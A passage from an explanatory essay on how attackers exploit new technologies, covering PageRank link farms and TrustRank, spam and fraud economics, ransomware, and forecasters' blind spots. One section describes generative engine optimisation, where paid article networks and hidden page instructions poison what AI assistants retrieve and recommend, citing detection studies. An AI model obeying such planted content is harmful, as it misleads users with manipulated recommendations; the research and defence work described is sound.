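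The personalised version is much harder to fool in this way. If the surfer never jumps to the farm and no outside page links to it, every page in it scores zero, however many supporters it has. Suppose a message board with a score of 1,000 has 100 links, one of them to the target. The link passes on 0.85 × 1,000/100 = 8.5, and the target can raise this to 8.5/(1 − 0.85²), or about 31, by exchanging links with one supporter. Further supporters add nothing. The spammer would gain more from links on other message boards, and fifteen such links would be worth as much as the thousand-page farm in the ordinary version.

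### Cheap pages and free links

Cost, not mathematics, was what kept a spammer from making 23,300 pages, and that cost fell. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that large farms had been "prohibitively expensive a few years ago" but had become very common, because registering domains and hosting websites now cost much less. Spirin and Han later wrote that running a farm cost dozens of times less than before and that the cost was still falling. Neither pair gives prices in dollars, so we can't work out when farms started to pay for themselves.

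Links from other people's pages also became cheaper. The 1998 paper had considered paid advertisements, but spammers found that they could post links for free in blog comments, guest books and open message boards. Some set up a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to the page they wanted to promote. People who linked to the manuals unknowingly raised that page's score. Other spammers bought expired domains, because links to the old sites still counted for a while.

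Spammers also learned to hide their work by cloaking, which means sending one page to the search engine and another to human visitors. A web server can recognize a search engine's program by the name it gives or by checking its internet address against a list. The search engine then indexes a page full of keywords, while visitors see an advertisement.

An experiment at IBM shows how well the farms worked. Eiron, McCurley and Tomlin (2004), in *Ranking the Web Frontier*, computed the ordinary PageRank of 100 million pages. Eleven of the top 20 were pornographic, and all eleven seemed to have got there by having large numbers of pages link to a single page. When the researchers limited the random surfer's jumps to two trusted sites, Microsoft and Yahoo, they found no pornography in the top 1,000.

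This result supports the 1998 claim, which concerned versions of PageRank with restricted jumps. But as Eiron and colleagues point out, those versions may have done well only because no one had attacked them directly. Spammers had built their farms to fool ordinary PageRank. If a search engine had announced that it would trust two sites, spammers would have tried to get links from pages near them.

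The team also ranked whole hosts (the named addresses of websites) instead of single pages, so that a thousand pages on one host would count only once. They judged this ranking less affected by manipulation, though 14 of the top 100 hosts looked questionable. They also found a pornography company with 1,442,013 host names under one domain, and could see no reason for so many except to manipulate such a ranking. The 1998 paper had described a very similar attack using many servers.

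### How much of the web was spam

Estimates of web spam from the early 2000s range from 6 to 22 per cent, according to Spirin and Han, partly because some researchers counted pages and others counted whole sites. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina summarise two samples of pages from 2002 and early 2003, in which reviewers classified 6.9 and 8.1 per cent as spam by hand. In a sample of sites from August 2003, the share was 18 per cent. A spam site may have anywhere from a handful of pages to a million, so a share of sites can't be converted into a share of pages.

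The samples were also small. The figure of 8.1 per cent comes from 61 spam pages among 751, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The 18 per cent comes from 135 spam sites among 748, and the researchers deliberately included more sites with high PageRanks than a random sample would have, so the figure is a poor estimate for the web as a whole but a better guide to what people saw when they searched.

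Spam rates also vary widely between parts of the web, which an average doesn't show. Spirin and Han cite one study that found spam on 9 per cent of Japanese pages and 25 per cent of French pages, and on 20 per cent of .com pages and 70 per cent of .biz pages.

### TrustRank and the attackers' replies

People can usually recognise a spam page, but no one can look at billions of pages. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed that experts check a few sites and a computer extend their judgement to the rest. Their method relied on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

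The team worked with 31 million sites from the AltaVista search engine. They first looked for sites from which a surfer could reach many others, since trust would spread furthest from those. Many of the leading candidates were spam, because spammers had copied the Open Directory, a large public catalogue of websites, along with all its links. The researchers dropped every candidate that no major web directory listed, examined 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178. Each had an identifiable owner, such as a university, government body or company, and was therefore unlikely to turn into spam soon.

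The computer then ran PageRank with jumps only to these 178 sites. The mathematics is the same as in the personalised PageRank of 1998, but a list of trusted sites for everyone replaces one user's favourites.

To test TrustRank, the team divided the sites into 20 groups, from the highest scores to the lowest, and checked a sample from each. Under ordinary PageRank, almost 20 per cent of the sites in the second-highest group were spam. Under TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually none, and the spam sites from PageRank's second group fell by seven groups on average. TrustRank did less well lower down, where 31 per cent of the sites in its eleventh group were spam. One of the researchers checked every sampled site himself, after learning from a search company's experts how they recognised spam, so another judge might have got somewhat different figures.

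TrustRank also put some honest sites at a disadvantage. More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so no trust could reach them, and a good new site among them scored the same as a spam site. The results also depended on the choice of trusted sites. *Topical TrustRank*, a later refinement, uses separate lists of trusted sites for different topics, and it reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1 per cent compared with the original.

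A spammer could still gain trust through a link from a trusted site, or from a page that such a site linked to. Blog comments made these links easy to get. In January 2005 Google introduced "nofollow", a tag that website owners could attach to links in readers' comments so that those links no longer improved anyone's ranking. This removed the reward for spamming blogs that used the tag. But a spammer who posts automatically has little reason to check which blogs use it, so blogs that did could still receive spam.

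Other spammers went after links that site owners had not marked. Spirin and Han report that in 2006 someone hijacked a website for prospective computer science students and filled it with links to pornography. They also report that when search engines began using users' clicks to improve their rankings, spammers used many computers to run programs that searched for a term and clicked on the spammers' own pages.

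Link farms changed as well. Replying to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Link Spam Alliances*, a practitioner wrote in Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* that good link spammers no longer connected their pages to one another, and instead got links from as many pages as possible. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had found the arrangement that gives the highest score, but a spammer also has to avoid being caught, and a thousand pages that link only to one target are easy to recognise.

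### Influencing what AI assistants recommend

An AI assistant with web search retrieves some pages, reads them and writes a single answer, often with a list of sources. A company that used to want the top search result now wants the assistant to name its product. Writing and placing web content for this purpose is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Some of it is harmless, such as stating a product's price clearly. *SafeGEO* (2026) treats the rest as a continuation of web spam, and cites a 2025 study of how sellers can rewrite product listings to appeal to AI systems.

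*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, finds strong laboratory evidence that a page can change an assistant's answer once the assistant has retrieved it. Getting the page retrieved is less certain, because the choice of pages varies with the assistant, the date, the user's location and the wording of the question. The review also points out that helpful edits and hidden instructions to the AI system both arrive as text on a page. Assistants can't guard against the instructions by ignoring all such text, because they need it to answer questions.

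*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites an earlier finding that user-generated content, such as posts on sites where anyone can write, made up around 30 per cent of the sources in AI answers to political questions. An attacker can add to this material as easily as spammers once added comments to blogs.

The most detailed evidence on a working operation comes from China. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, invented a company and paid a GEO firm to publish two articles promoting it. They then identified other clients of the accounts that published the articles, found more accounts promoting those clients, and repeated the process. This led them to 1,985 accounts on three content platforms, with 466,357 promotional articles. They inferred nearly all of these from posting patterns and wording, and the only articles they know were paid for are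 their own two. In a manual check of a sample of accounts, the method was right about 92 per cent of the time.

Most of the articles promote ordinary products, such as skin creams and bicycles. Many are rankings that answer a shopper's question and list the client first. The typical account on Bilibili, the platform where the team had the most complete data, has nine followers. The operation doesn't need human readers as long as search engines and AI assistants find the articles.

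The team then put shoppers' questions to nine assistants, Chinese and American. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 per cent of the cited pages that the team could retrieve. Counting copies on other websites raised the share to 7.2 per cent, and counting every page that named the client raised it to 20 per cent. The last figure is an upper limit, because it includes genuine reviews. Baidu's assistant cited the network most, largely through a publishing platform that Baidu owns.

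In a second set of questions, eight assistants named the network's client in 52 per cent of answers and the leading brand in the same category in 68 per cent. Tang and colleagues write in their summary that their work demonstrates that such articles are effective. The comparison doesn't show this, because we don't know how often the assistants would have named these clients without the network. Clients that published more articles were not named more often, and some also had independent coverage. A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 gave better evidence of an effect. It showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a product as the best of its kind within days. Because the product did not exist, the assistants could not have recommended it on its merits.

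Defenders have begun to respond. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a system in which the AI model, before writing an answer, sorts search results into those it may use as evidence, those it may use only as a fallback and those it must ignore. The model judges each result by its text, with the help of a library of past experience. Tang and colleagues doubt that checking text is enough, since each article in the network looks ordinary on its own. They recommend looking at how accounts behave. On Bilibili, accounts promoting the typical client shared 61.5 per cent of their active weeks with another account promoting the same client, about twice what chance would produce.

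The network's articles changed after the broadcast, which had used ranked lists as its example. Ranked lists fell from 50 per cent of the network's main Bilibili articles in December 2025 to 18 per cent in September 2026, while articles built around a shopper's question became more common. The timing suggests evasion but doesn't prove it, because clients may have started to order something else. One bicycle brand's campaign kept its ranked lists until the end of August and then dropped nearly all of them within days. Many of the new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, and then praised the brand.

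## When attackers arrive: the economics of spam, fraud and ransomware

Spammers built link farms when web pages became cheap and a high search ranking was worth money. Other attackers who want money tend to appear when an attack becomes profitable, so a forecaster who can estimate its costs and returns has some idea of when to expect them.

### The entry condition

Suppose an attacker can try a scam on *N* people. It works on a share *p* of them and brings in *g* dollars per success. Setting it up costs *F* dollars, and each attempt costs another *c* dollars. The scam pays when

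N × p × g > F + N × c

An attack meets the entry condition when its expected return exceeds its cost. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) puts this as the average gain from an attack having to exceed its cost. Herley counts failed attempts in the average, and his costs include finding suitable victims and turning whatever the attacker steals into money.

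If an average attempt earns more than it costs (*pg* is greater than *c*), the scam becomes profitable once the number of targets exceeds *F*/(*pg* − *c*). Otherwise, extra targets only add to the loss.

A hypothetical new payment app doubles its users every year. Scamming them would cost an attacker $50,000 a year for software and fake websites, plus one cent to message each user. One user in 10,000 would fall for the scam and lose $300, so the attacker would take in an average of three cents per user and keep two after paying for the message. The attacker would need 2.5 million users to break even.

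| Year | Users | Return | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | $15,000 | $55,000 | −$40,000 |
| 2 | 1 million | $30,000 | $60,000 | −$30,000 |
| 3 | 2 million | $60,000 | $70,000 | −$10,000 |
| 4 | 4 million | $120,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| 5 | 8 million | $240,000 | $130,000 | $110,000 |

For three years, no sensible thief attacks the app because the scam would not be profitable. In year 4 it becomes profitable, although the app is no weaker and the thieves are no more skilful.

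A forecaster could mistake the three quiet years for evidence that the app is safe. Suppose the forecaster began by thinking it equally likely that the scam would fool one user in 10,000 or one in 40,000. At one in 40,000, a message costs a cent and earns three-quarters of a cent, so the scam never pays. But both rates predict three quiet years, so after those years the forecaster should still think them equally likely. A quiet fourth year would be some evidence of safety, although thieves might have been slow to notice the opportunity.

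Competition also limits how many attackers arrive. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, point out that the easiest victims attract several attackers, who must share what those victims own. If two thieves split the returns in year 5, each earns $120,000 but spends $130,000. The app needs more than 10 million users before both can make a profit.

Growth in users matters most for what Herley calls scalable attacks, such as spam and worms, which cost very little more when the number of targets doubles. If a criminal has to research each victim or talk to them for hours, the cost per attempt is high, and having more users to target doesn't reduce it, though AI systems that do the research and talking might.

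### What pharmacy spam earned

Spammers don't publish their sales figures, so outsiders long had to guess how often spam led to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured this in *Spamalytics* (2008) by diverting spam that criminals were already sending through Storm, a network of hijacked computers.

Most of Storm's computers received their orders through relays, which were also hijacked machines. The researchers infected eight of their own computers so that Storm would use them as relays. In the orders passing through, they replaced the spam's links with links to their own websites. One site closely copied an online pharmacy that Storm advertised. A visitor could fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error message, so the team never took anyone's card details. The researchers argued that swapping the links could only reduce harm, since the recipients would otherwise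 have received the same spam with a link to the real site.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the relays passed on instructions to send 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about 24 per cent of them. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempts to buy something, or one attempt for every 12.4 million emails. The attempted purchases were worth $2,731.88 in total, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. Some of these customers might have changed their minds before paying.

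The team estimated that its relays handled about 1.5 per cent of Storm's network. On that basis, the whole pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days it was active. Kanich and colleagues contrast this with a claim by IBM's Joshua Corman that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day".

Even the lower figure doesn't mean the spam was profitable. Spam-sending services reportedly charged just under $80 per million messages. The attempted purchases came to $7.86 per million messages, and a spammer advertising someone else's pharmacy would have kept about half of that. A spammer who paid that rate to send the messages would have lost about 95 per cent of the money.

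Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suggest that its operators were selling the drugs themselves, using computers they had already hijacked. The pharmacy spam and the spam that spread Storm itself went to almost the same mix of email providers, which is some evidence for this. If so, the main cost was the labour of two or three good programmers. A forecaster who put the market price of sending into the entry condition would have predicted no such spam. The entry condition should use the cost to whoever can carry out the attack most cheaply.

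With only 28 attempted purchases, the true average for a campaign of this size could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 40. Even 40 purchases would not have come close to covering the market price. The researchers caution strongly against applying their rates to other spam, and rates differed widely even between their own campaigns. Storm also sent fake greeting cards that asked people to download a program. About 84 million of these emails led 316 people to run the team's harmless substitute, a success rate 47 times that of the pharmacy spam.

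Success rates also depend on defenders. The researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists, and only about 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to their Gmail accounts reached the inbox. At Hotmail, none did. Email providers can make spam unprofitable by installing better filters, even without catching any spammers.

### The banks behind the spam

After a customer clicks a spam link, the seller still needs a website, a supplier and a bank that accepts card payments. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for the step spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, traced many of them to sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and bought products from some of those sites.

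The team tried to place 120 orders, and 76 card payments were authorised. Only 13 banks handled these payments for the sellers. The team weighted the sites by how much spam advertised them, and estimated that three banks served over 95 per cent of the trade. They could not buy from every site, so the estimate assumes that sites run by the same sales organisation used the same bank. Their purchases supported this assumption, with two small exceptions.

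Other parts of the business were also concentrated, but much easier to replace than the banks. One company had registered almost 40 per cent of the web domains, but a spammer could buy new ones in bulk for less than a dollar each. A thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost between $5 and $10. By contrast, a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to set up, and few banks knowingly accepted these sellers. The team placed more orders over the next four months and found that many sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

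Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to pay the banks that served spammers. Investigators could use a few test purchases to update a list of those banks faster than sellers could find new ones. This would reduce the gain per success in the entry condition for many campaigns at once, however much spam got past the filters. They preferred this to pressuring the sellers' banks directly, which they thought would be slow. Selling the goods may also have been legal in those banks' countries. They still expected significant political difficulties, though American card issuers had already stopped paying for some kinds of online gambling. Their plan also relied on Visa and Mastercard being the only payment networks that reached enough Western customers, so it wouldn't stop a criminal who could persuade or force victims to pay some other way.

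### Attacks that work but don't pay

Florêncio and Herley cite a survey in which 90 per cent of people reused passwords and 20 per cent had used a pet's name or an important date as a password. Yet they also cite estimates that fewer than 5 per cent of users had an account hijacked each year. If attackers exploited every weakness they could find, far more people would have been victims.

They give the example of a woman whose password for a bank account holding $100 is her dog's name. A thief who knew this could easily take the money, but thieves don't know which customers to try. Suppose that 1 per cent of people use their dog's name as their banking password, and that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. If these facts are independent, all three hold for one person in a million. The thief then has to search for the details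 of a million people to steal $100, which is a hundredth of a cent per person, and if a hundred thieves try this, each can expect a dollar.

So careless customers are safer because most people are careless in other ways. They lose this protection if too many of them adopt the same habit. In the example, raising each of the three shares from 1 to 10 per cent would make the search a thousand times as profitable.

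Thieves might earn more by choosing their victims, but Herley shows how hard this can be. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a thief needs one success in 20 attempts to profit. The thief must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. In figures Herley cites, mammograms flagged women with breast cancer only about 14 times as often as women without it, even though doctors had decades of data to learn from.

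Attackers can also ignore a flaw because they have an easier alternative. Researchers found a way to use European payment cards without knowing the PIN. The card system handled hundreds of millions of transactions a day, but Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to use the method, because European shops also accepted American cards, which didn't need a PIN. If those cards had disappeared, the flaw might have become worth exploiting.

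Their argument explains why a list of possible attacks is a poor forecast of actual ones. However, the percentages in the dog example are made up, and the model deliberately covers only criminals who want money from ordinary internet users. It excludes people who want revenge, fame or one particular victim's secrets, and these attackers may spend far more on an attack than it could earn.

### Fraud after the payment problem

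Donald Davies correctly predicted in 1965 that people would pay shops over computer networks. In 1995, Clifford Stoll wrongly predicted that online shopping would fail, but he was right to worry about the safety of sending money online.

The most recent official figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which has collected reports from the public since 2000. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares IC3's 2025 figures with those from a decade earlier. FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026) gives the exact totals. The last column divides losses by complaints.

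| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 288,000 | $1 billion | about $3,500 |
| 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | about $19,300 |
| 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | about $20,700 |

Most of the increase came after 2020, when losses were $4.2 billion, according to CyberScoop. Over the decade, complaints rose about three and a half times, and the loss per complaint rose about six times. Criminals seem to have gained more from taking larger sums than from reaching more victims, so a forecast of victim numbers alone would have missed most of the growth.

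These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and people may have become more willing to report fraud. Herley warns that some popular survey-based estimates of cybercrime losses were wrong by orders of magnitude. The FBI adds up individual complaints, which avoids multiplying a few extreme survey answers by the whole population but misses victims who never complain.

The kind of fraud that worried Stoll accounts for little of the total. IC3 lists $282 million in losses from credit card and cheque fraud in 2025, just over 1 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, since many cardholders complain to their bank instead of the FBI. Victims lost $8.6 billion to investment fraud and another $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a thief typically poses as a manager or supplier and asks a company to send money. In these scams the victims often make the payment themselves, so even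 a secure payment system will carry it out.

More than half of the losses in 2025, $11.4 billion, involved cryptocurrency. This figure overlaps with the other categories, because the victim of an investment scam may pay in cryptocurrency. Herley's account of bank theft suggests why thieves like cryptocurrency. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so a thief with a stolen password also needed a money mule to receive the transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. Each mule could handle only one or two transfers, so recruiting them was the main limit on the business.

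Victims can send cryptocurrency straight to a thief, and the payments generally can't be reversed unless the recipient cooperates. The FBI's figures don't show how much of the $11.4 billion thieves would have obtained without cryptocurrency. But a forecaster who considered only whether cryptocurrency was hard to steal or forge would have missed how useful it is to thieves who persuade owners to hand it over.

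### How ransomware came together

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2018 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research organisation CNA wrote four scenarios for cybersecurity in 2025. They took attackers into account. In one scenario, quantum computers spread to criminal networks. In another, catastrophic security failures split the internet between large technology companies and nationalist governments. In the third, an AI system found intruders and repaired weaknesses across a heavily monitored network. In the fourth, people used several digital identities to escape overly precise data about their lives.

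Merrill and Weber (2025) review the scenarios seven years later in *Cybersecurity futures 2025*. They credit the scenarios with anticipating sudden advances in AI and rivalry between governments over advanced technology, but call the failure to foresee ransomware "an ironic and unacceptable miss". They say ransomware changed the threats people face through new business models, not technical advances, and blame the miss on their Berkeley centre's focus on technologies "rather than economic organization and incentives".

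Their diagnosis is plausible but incomplete, because Herley, who wrote about little except incentives, also underrated ransomware. He described it in one sentence as a possible strategy that worked best against people without good backups. He was thinking mainly of ordinary internet users, whose files seldom bring a large ransom. To foresee ransomware, a forecaster had to combine three developments and apply them to richer victims.

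Encryption gave attackers a way to profit from data that is worth little to them. Willis Ware had assumed in 1967 that outsiders would spend on an attack according to what the information was worth to them. A hospital's appointment book is worth little to a thief, but the hospital can't work without it, so a thief who encrypts it can charge the hospital to get it back. Public-key cryptography makes this easier because the thief can lock the files with one key and keep the key that unlocks them off the hospital's computers.

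The thief also needed a payment that banks couldn't reverse, which cryptocurrency provided. The remaining development was ransomware-as-a-service, a division of labour in which developers supply the software and other criminals carry out the attacks, usually giving the developers a share of the ransom. Merrill and Weber say this allowed many more attackers to take part.

An invented example shows why all three mattered. A gang spends $100,000 a year on 200 attempts to break into companies, and four succeed. If it can only copy files and sell them for $2,000 per company, it earns $8,000 and loses $92,000. Suppose instead it encrypts the files and two of the four companies pay $100,000 each. If they pay by bank transfer and the banks recover nine-tenths of the money, the gang keeps $20,000 and still loses $80,000.

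If payments can't be reversed, the gang keeps the full $200,000, which leaves $100,000 after the cost of its break-ins. But it also needs reliable software, a payment site and negotiators, which cost $500,000 a year, so on its own it would lose $400,000. Suppose a developer provides all this to 20 such gangs for a fifth of their ransoms. Each gang makes a profit of $60,000, and the developer collects $800,000 and makes a profit of $300,000. If any of the three parts is missing, someone in the business loses money, so a forecaster who studied each part separately could reasonably have dismissed each one.

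Companies also make good targets for an attacker who works on one victim at a time. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argued that such attackers need victims whose value is easy to see and far above average. A company's size is usually public, so the attacker can skip much of the research that makes it unprofitable to guess people's passwords from their dogs' names.

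Some of this was visible before 2018. Levchenko and colleagues had described how spammers once ran every part of their business but later rented hijacked computers and earned commissions of 30 to 50 per cent from online stores. A forecaster who knew that trade could have asked what else criminals might sell in the same way. To predict when ransomware would take off, the forecaster would still have needed to estimate how many companies lacked good backups and how many would pay a ransom.

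The size of the miss depends on what one counts. According to The National CIO Review's *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025*, the FBI received just over 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, fewer than four in every thousand complaints. Ransomware is not among the ten costliest types of crime in the FBI's data, so reported losses were below $282 million. That figure may not include much of the cost when a hospital or factory has to stop work. But Americans reported losing at least 30 times as much to investment fraud, which Merrill and Weber do not mention among the things they missed.

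## Why forecasters leave attackers out

Merrill and Weber said their centre failed to foresee ransomware because it was more interested in technology than in incentives. Other forecasters left attackers out for other reasons. Six explanations are plausible, and each fits some forecasts but not others.

### Data from before the attackers came

When Licklider and Taylor published their forecast in 1968, the ARPANET did not yet exist, so no one had attacked it. Many technologies have an early period with few attacks, before attacking them becomes worthwhile.

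Ware had no more data in 1967, though, and he foresaw break-ins by asking what the information would be worth to an outsider. Thirty years later, other forecasters had plenty of data but made little use of it. In "The Long Boom", published in Wired in July 1997, Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden described 25 years of prosperity to come, driven largely by new technology. By then there had been a major internet worm and three years of commercial spam. Arnold (1996), writing in the magazine Upside, had already included both a forecast of over a trillion messages a year and news of an email that wiped the recipient's hard drive. Schwartz and Leyden expected entrepreneurs to make online payments safe, and electronic cash to gain acceptance around 1998. They also expected Americans to be able to vote from home by 2008, but did not mention in that passage that anyone might tamper with the votes.

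Even plentiful data can mislead, because organisations mostly record the attacks that got through. *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, Granneman's notes on a book by Schneier, gives the example of a home that no one has broken into. The owner can't tell whether no burglar has tried or many have tried and failed.

Suppose a company receives 2,000 malicious emails a day and each has a one in a thousand chance of getting past the filter. The company records the ones that get through, which average two a day. If attackers double their efforts, the average rises to four. But by chance, the company would have recorded four or more on one day in seven before the increase, and it will record two or fewer on almost one day in four afterwards, so it may take some time to notice that attacks have doubled. If the average falls to one, the company can't tell from its records whether the attackers lost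 interest or the filter improved.

Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data*, measured this effect with about a year of email records from each of two organisations. A research institute at the University of Southern California received an average of 2,233 unwanted or dangerous emails a day, and an unnamed technology company received 184. The team used a standard statistical model and a neural network to predict the next day's count, first for all these emails and then for smaller and smaller subsets. From the institute's emails, they removed the most common kinds first, starting with marketing, until only emails with viruses remained.

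The forecasts got worse as the team removed more emails, and they worsened more than when the team removed emails at random. The neural network usually did better than the statistical model, but it lost most of its advantage when few emails remained. The counts came from the organisations' filtering systems, so the researchers simulated successful attacks rather than observing them. Giving the neural network a forecast of all the attempts was a partial remedy, since it improved the network's predictions of the rarer emails at the institute. A company that keeps records of failed attacks should therefore be able to forecast successful ones more accurately.

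### Early users who trust each other

The ARPANET's designers worked among colleagues, and several later gave this as a reason they had not worried more about abuse. Stoll belonged to much the same community. In his 1995 Newsweek essay, quoted in The 1995 Blog's *Classic off-target essay appeared 20 years ago* (2015), he wrote that in two decades online he had met "great people" and "even caught a hacker or two". He also warned readers about abuse.

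Forecasters can overlook attackers even without a friendly community around them. IDC did so in 2025 when it published its forecast of a billion AI agents, although it was well known by then that the internet was full of strangers and that some of them were thieves.

A new network usually has users who trust each other and little to steal, so it is hard to tell how much each one leads forecasters to leave out attackers. Early web search is some evidence that trust matters, because anyone could publish a page, most publishers were strangers to each other, and Brin and Page did think about manipulation. But this is only one case, and by 1998 they could also see the spam, which may be why they thought about it.

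### Forecasts with something to sell

A company that wants customers has a reason not to dwell on theft. In *E-Money (That's What I Want)*, a Wired article from December 1994, Bruce Wilson of the payment company CyberCash promised "financial communications that will be safe and secure and convenient". Protection from thieves was part of what Wilson was selling. He presented theft as a problem CyberCash would solve, and gave customers no idea how much fraud to expect.

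Other sellers benefit from drawing attention to attackers. Paul Clermont, an information technology consultant, put security first among his predictions for 2016. In *Technology Forecasting Is Not Just About Technology*, Clermont (2016) expected the growing number of break-ins to push companies and governments to take stronger action, creating opportunities for small firms with clever security tools. He also expected terrorist recruiters' use of social networks to bring pressure for regulation.

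Clermont admitted that forecasters tend to predict what they want to see, and that he had argued for better security a few months earlier. A commercial interest can therefore bias a forecast in either direction. A payment company gains if customers expect little fraud, and a company that sells fraud detection gains if customers expect a lot.

### Questions that leave no room for attackers

IDC's email forecast of 2000 estimated volume, which didn't require predicting who would send the messages. Capability forecasts also leave attackers out, often with good reason, because what an AI system can do doesn't depend on how many people will want to misuse it.

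But forecasters can include attackers even when the question is about volume or adoption. When IDC forecast email traffic again in 2005, it estimated the number of spam messages separately. Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, discussed the growth of online commerce in the late 1990s and called security concerns the number one challenge to its acceptance. It reported that an anonymous group had emailed 2,300 customers of two sports websites, telling them that their credit card numbers had been accessed and quoting the last eight digits. A forecaster predicting how many people would shop online had good reason to consider how other customers would react to such news.

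Whoever commissions a forecast can easily get attackers included by asking about them. A bank that asks how many customers will use a new payment service could also ask how many payments will be fraudulent and how many customers will leave because of the fraud.

### Designers and the security mindset

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) argues that designers are so busy making their systems work that they don't stop to notice how someone could make them fail. Schneier contrasts this ordinary engineering approach with the security mindset, which he illustrates with a toy ant farm that he and a friend once opened. Inside was a card to send to the manufacturer, which would post ants to whatever address the buyer wrote on it. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

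Several readers replied that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly study unintended failures. Cahalan added that such failures are often far more likely than attacks, so it can be better to listen to the engineer.

The people who promoted metadata standards in the late 1990s fit Schneier's description. Metadata is information about other information, such as the title and keywords of a web page. If every maker of washing machines described its products in the same format, a shopper could search all of them at once. The writer Cory Doctorow called this a pipe dream in *Metacrap* (2001) and gave seven reasons. The first was that people lie. Suppliers compete for customers, so those who gain from false descriptions will write them. He added that people are lazy and careless, and that rival manufacturers would never agree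 on which features to list first.

Doctorow then recommended Google's method of counting links, which he wrote could produce "extremely reliable guesses" about a page's reputation. He thought links were more trustworthy than descriptions that people write in order to be found, but spammers soon began making links for the same purpose. Elsewhere in the essay, he observed that any agreed measure favours whatever scores well on it, as television ratings favoured half-hour shows over music videos. If he had applied this to links, he might have foreseen link farms. He may still have been right that links were more reliable than keywords, since making a link farm takes more work than adding words to a page.

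Brin and Page are a counterexample, since they were designers who knew more than Doctorow about how people might manipulate links. Security specialists can also misjudge attackers, as Herley did when he underrated ransomware. A forecaster can notice a weakness without knowing whether anyone will find it worth exploiting, or what attackers will do once someone repairs it. In his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier asks engineers to imagine an opponent who constantly tries new ways in, but that is advice for building a system, not for predicting how often attacks on it will succeed.

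There is little research on whether the security mindset exists as a distinct skill. For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals who strongly believed they had it. From their answers, the team identified three parts: watching for anything odd, investigating it to find a flaw, and judging whether the flaw matters. The researchers selected people for this belief, so the interviews can't show whether such people foresee more attacks than other engineers.

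### Opponents who respond

Extending a trend works only if the people behind it keep behaving as they did. The economist Robert Lucas made a version of this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976. A model built from past data describes how people behaved under past policies. If a government uses the model to choose a new policy, people will adjust, and the relationships in the model may no longer hold.

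Fort Knox, where the United States stores gold, is a common example. No one has ever robbed it, however much or little the government spent on guards. Thieves stay away because of the guards, but an analyst who looked only at the figures for spending and robberies would conclude that guards make no difference and recommend dismissing them. To predict what would happen without guards, the analyst has to consider what thieves want and how hard it would be for them to get it.

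A forecast can also change behaviour by itself, an effect researchers call performative prediction. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because a forecast from a respected source would affect the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills with drivers who believed the prediction.

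In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose that a bank will do nothing about a new scam if it expects no victims, and 20 per cent of its customers will then lose money. For every percentage point of victims that a forecaster predicts, the bank spends enough on protection to reduce the share by 0.6 points. If *x* is the forecast and *y* the outcome, both in per cent, then

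y = 20 − 0.6x

A forecast of 0 per cent leads to an outcome of 20 per cent, and a forecast of 20 per cent leads to 8 per cent, so both are wrong. But if the forecast *x* equals the outcome *y*, then 1.6*x* = 20, so a forecast of 12.5 per cent comes true. The three economists proved that such a forecast always exists if the outcome has a fixed range, such as 0 to 100 per cent, and does not jump as the forecast changes.

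The forecaster can also find the right answer by trial and error. Someone who starts at 20 and then predicts each year what happened the year before will predict 8, then 15.2, then 10.9, then 13.5, and approach 12.5. The forecasts converge because each point in the forecast changes the outcome by less than a point. If the bank reacted strongly enough for each point to change the outcome by more than a point, the forecasts would swing further and further from the right answer.

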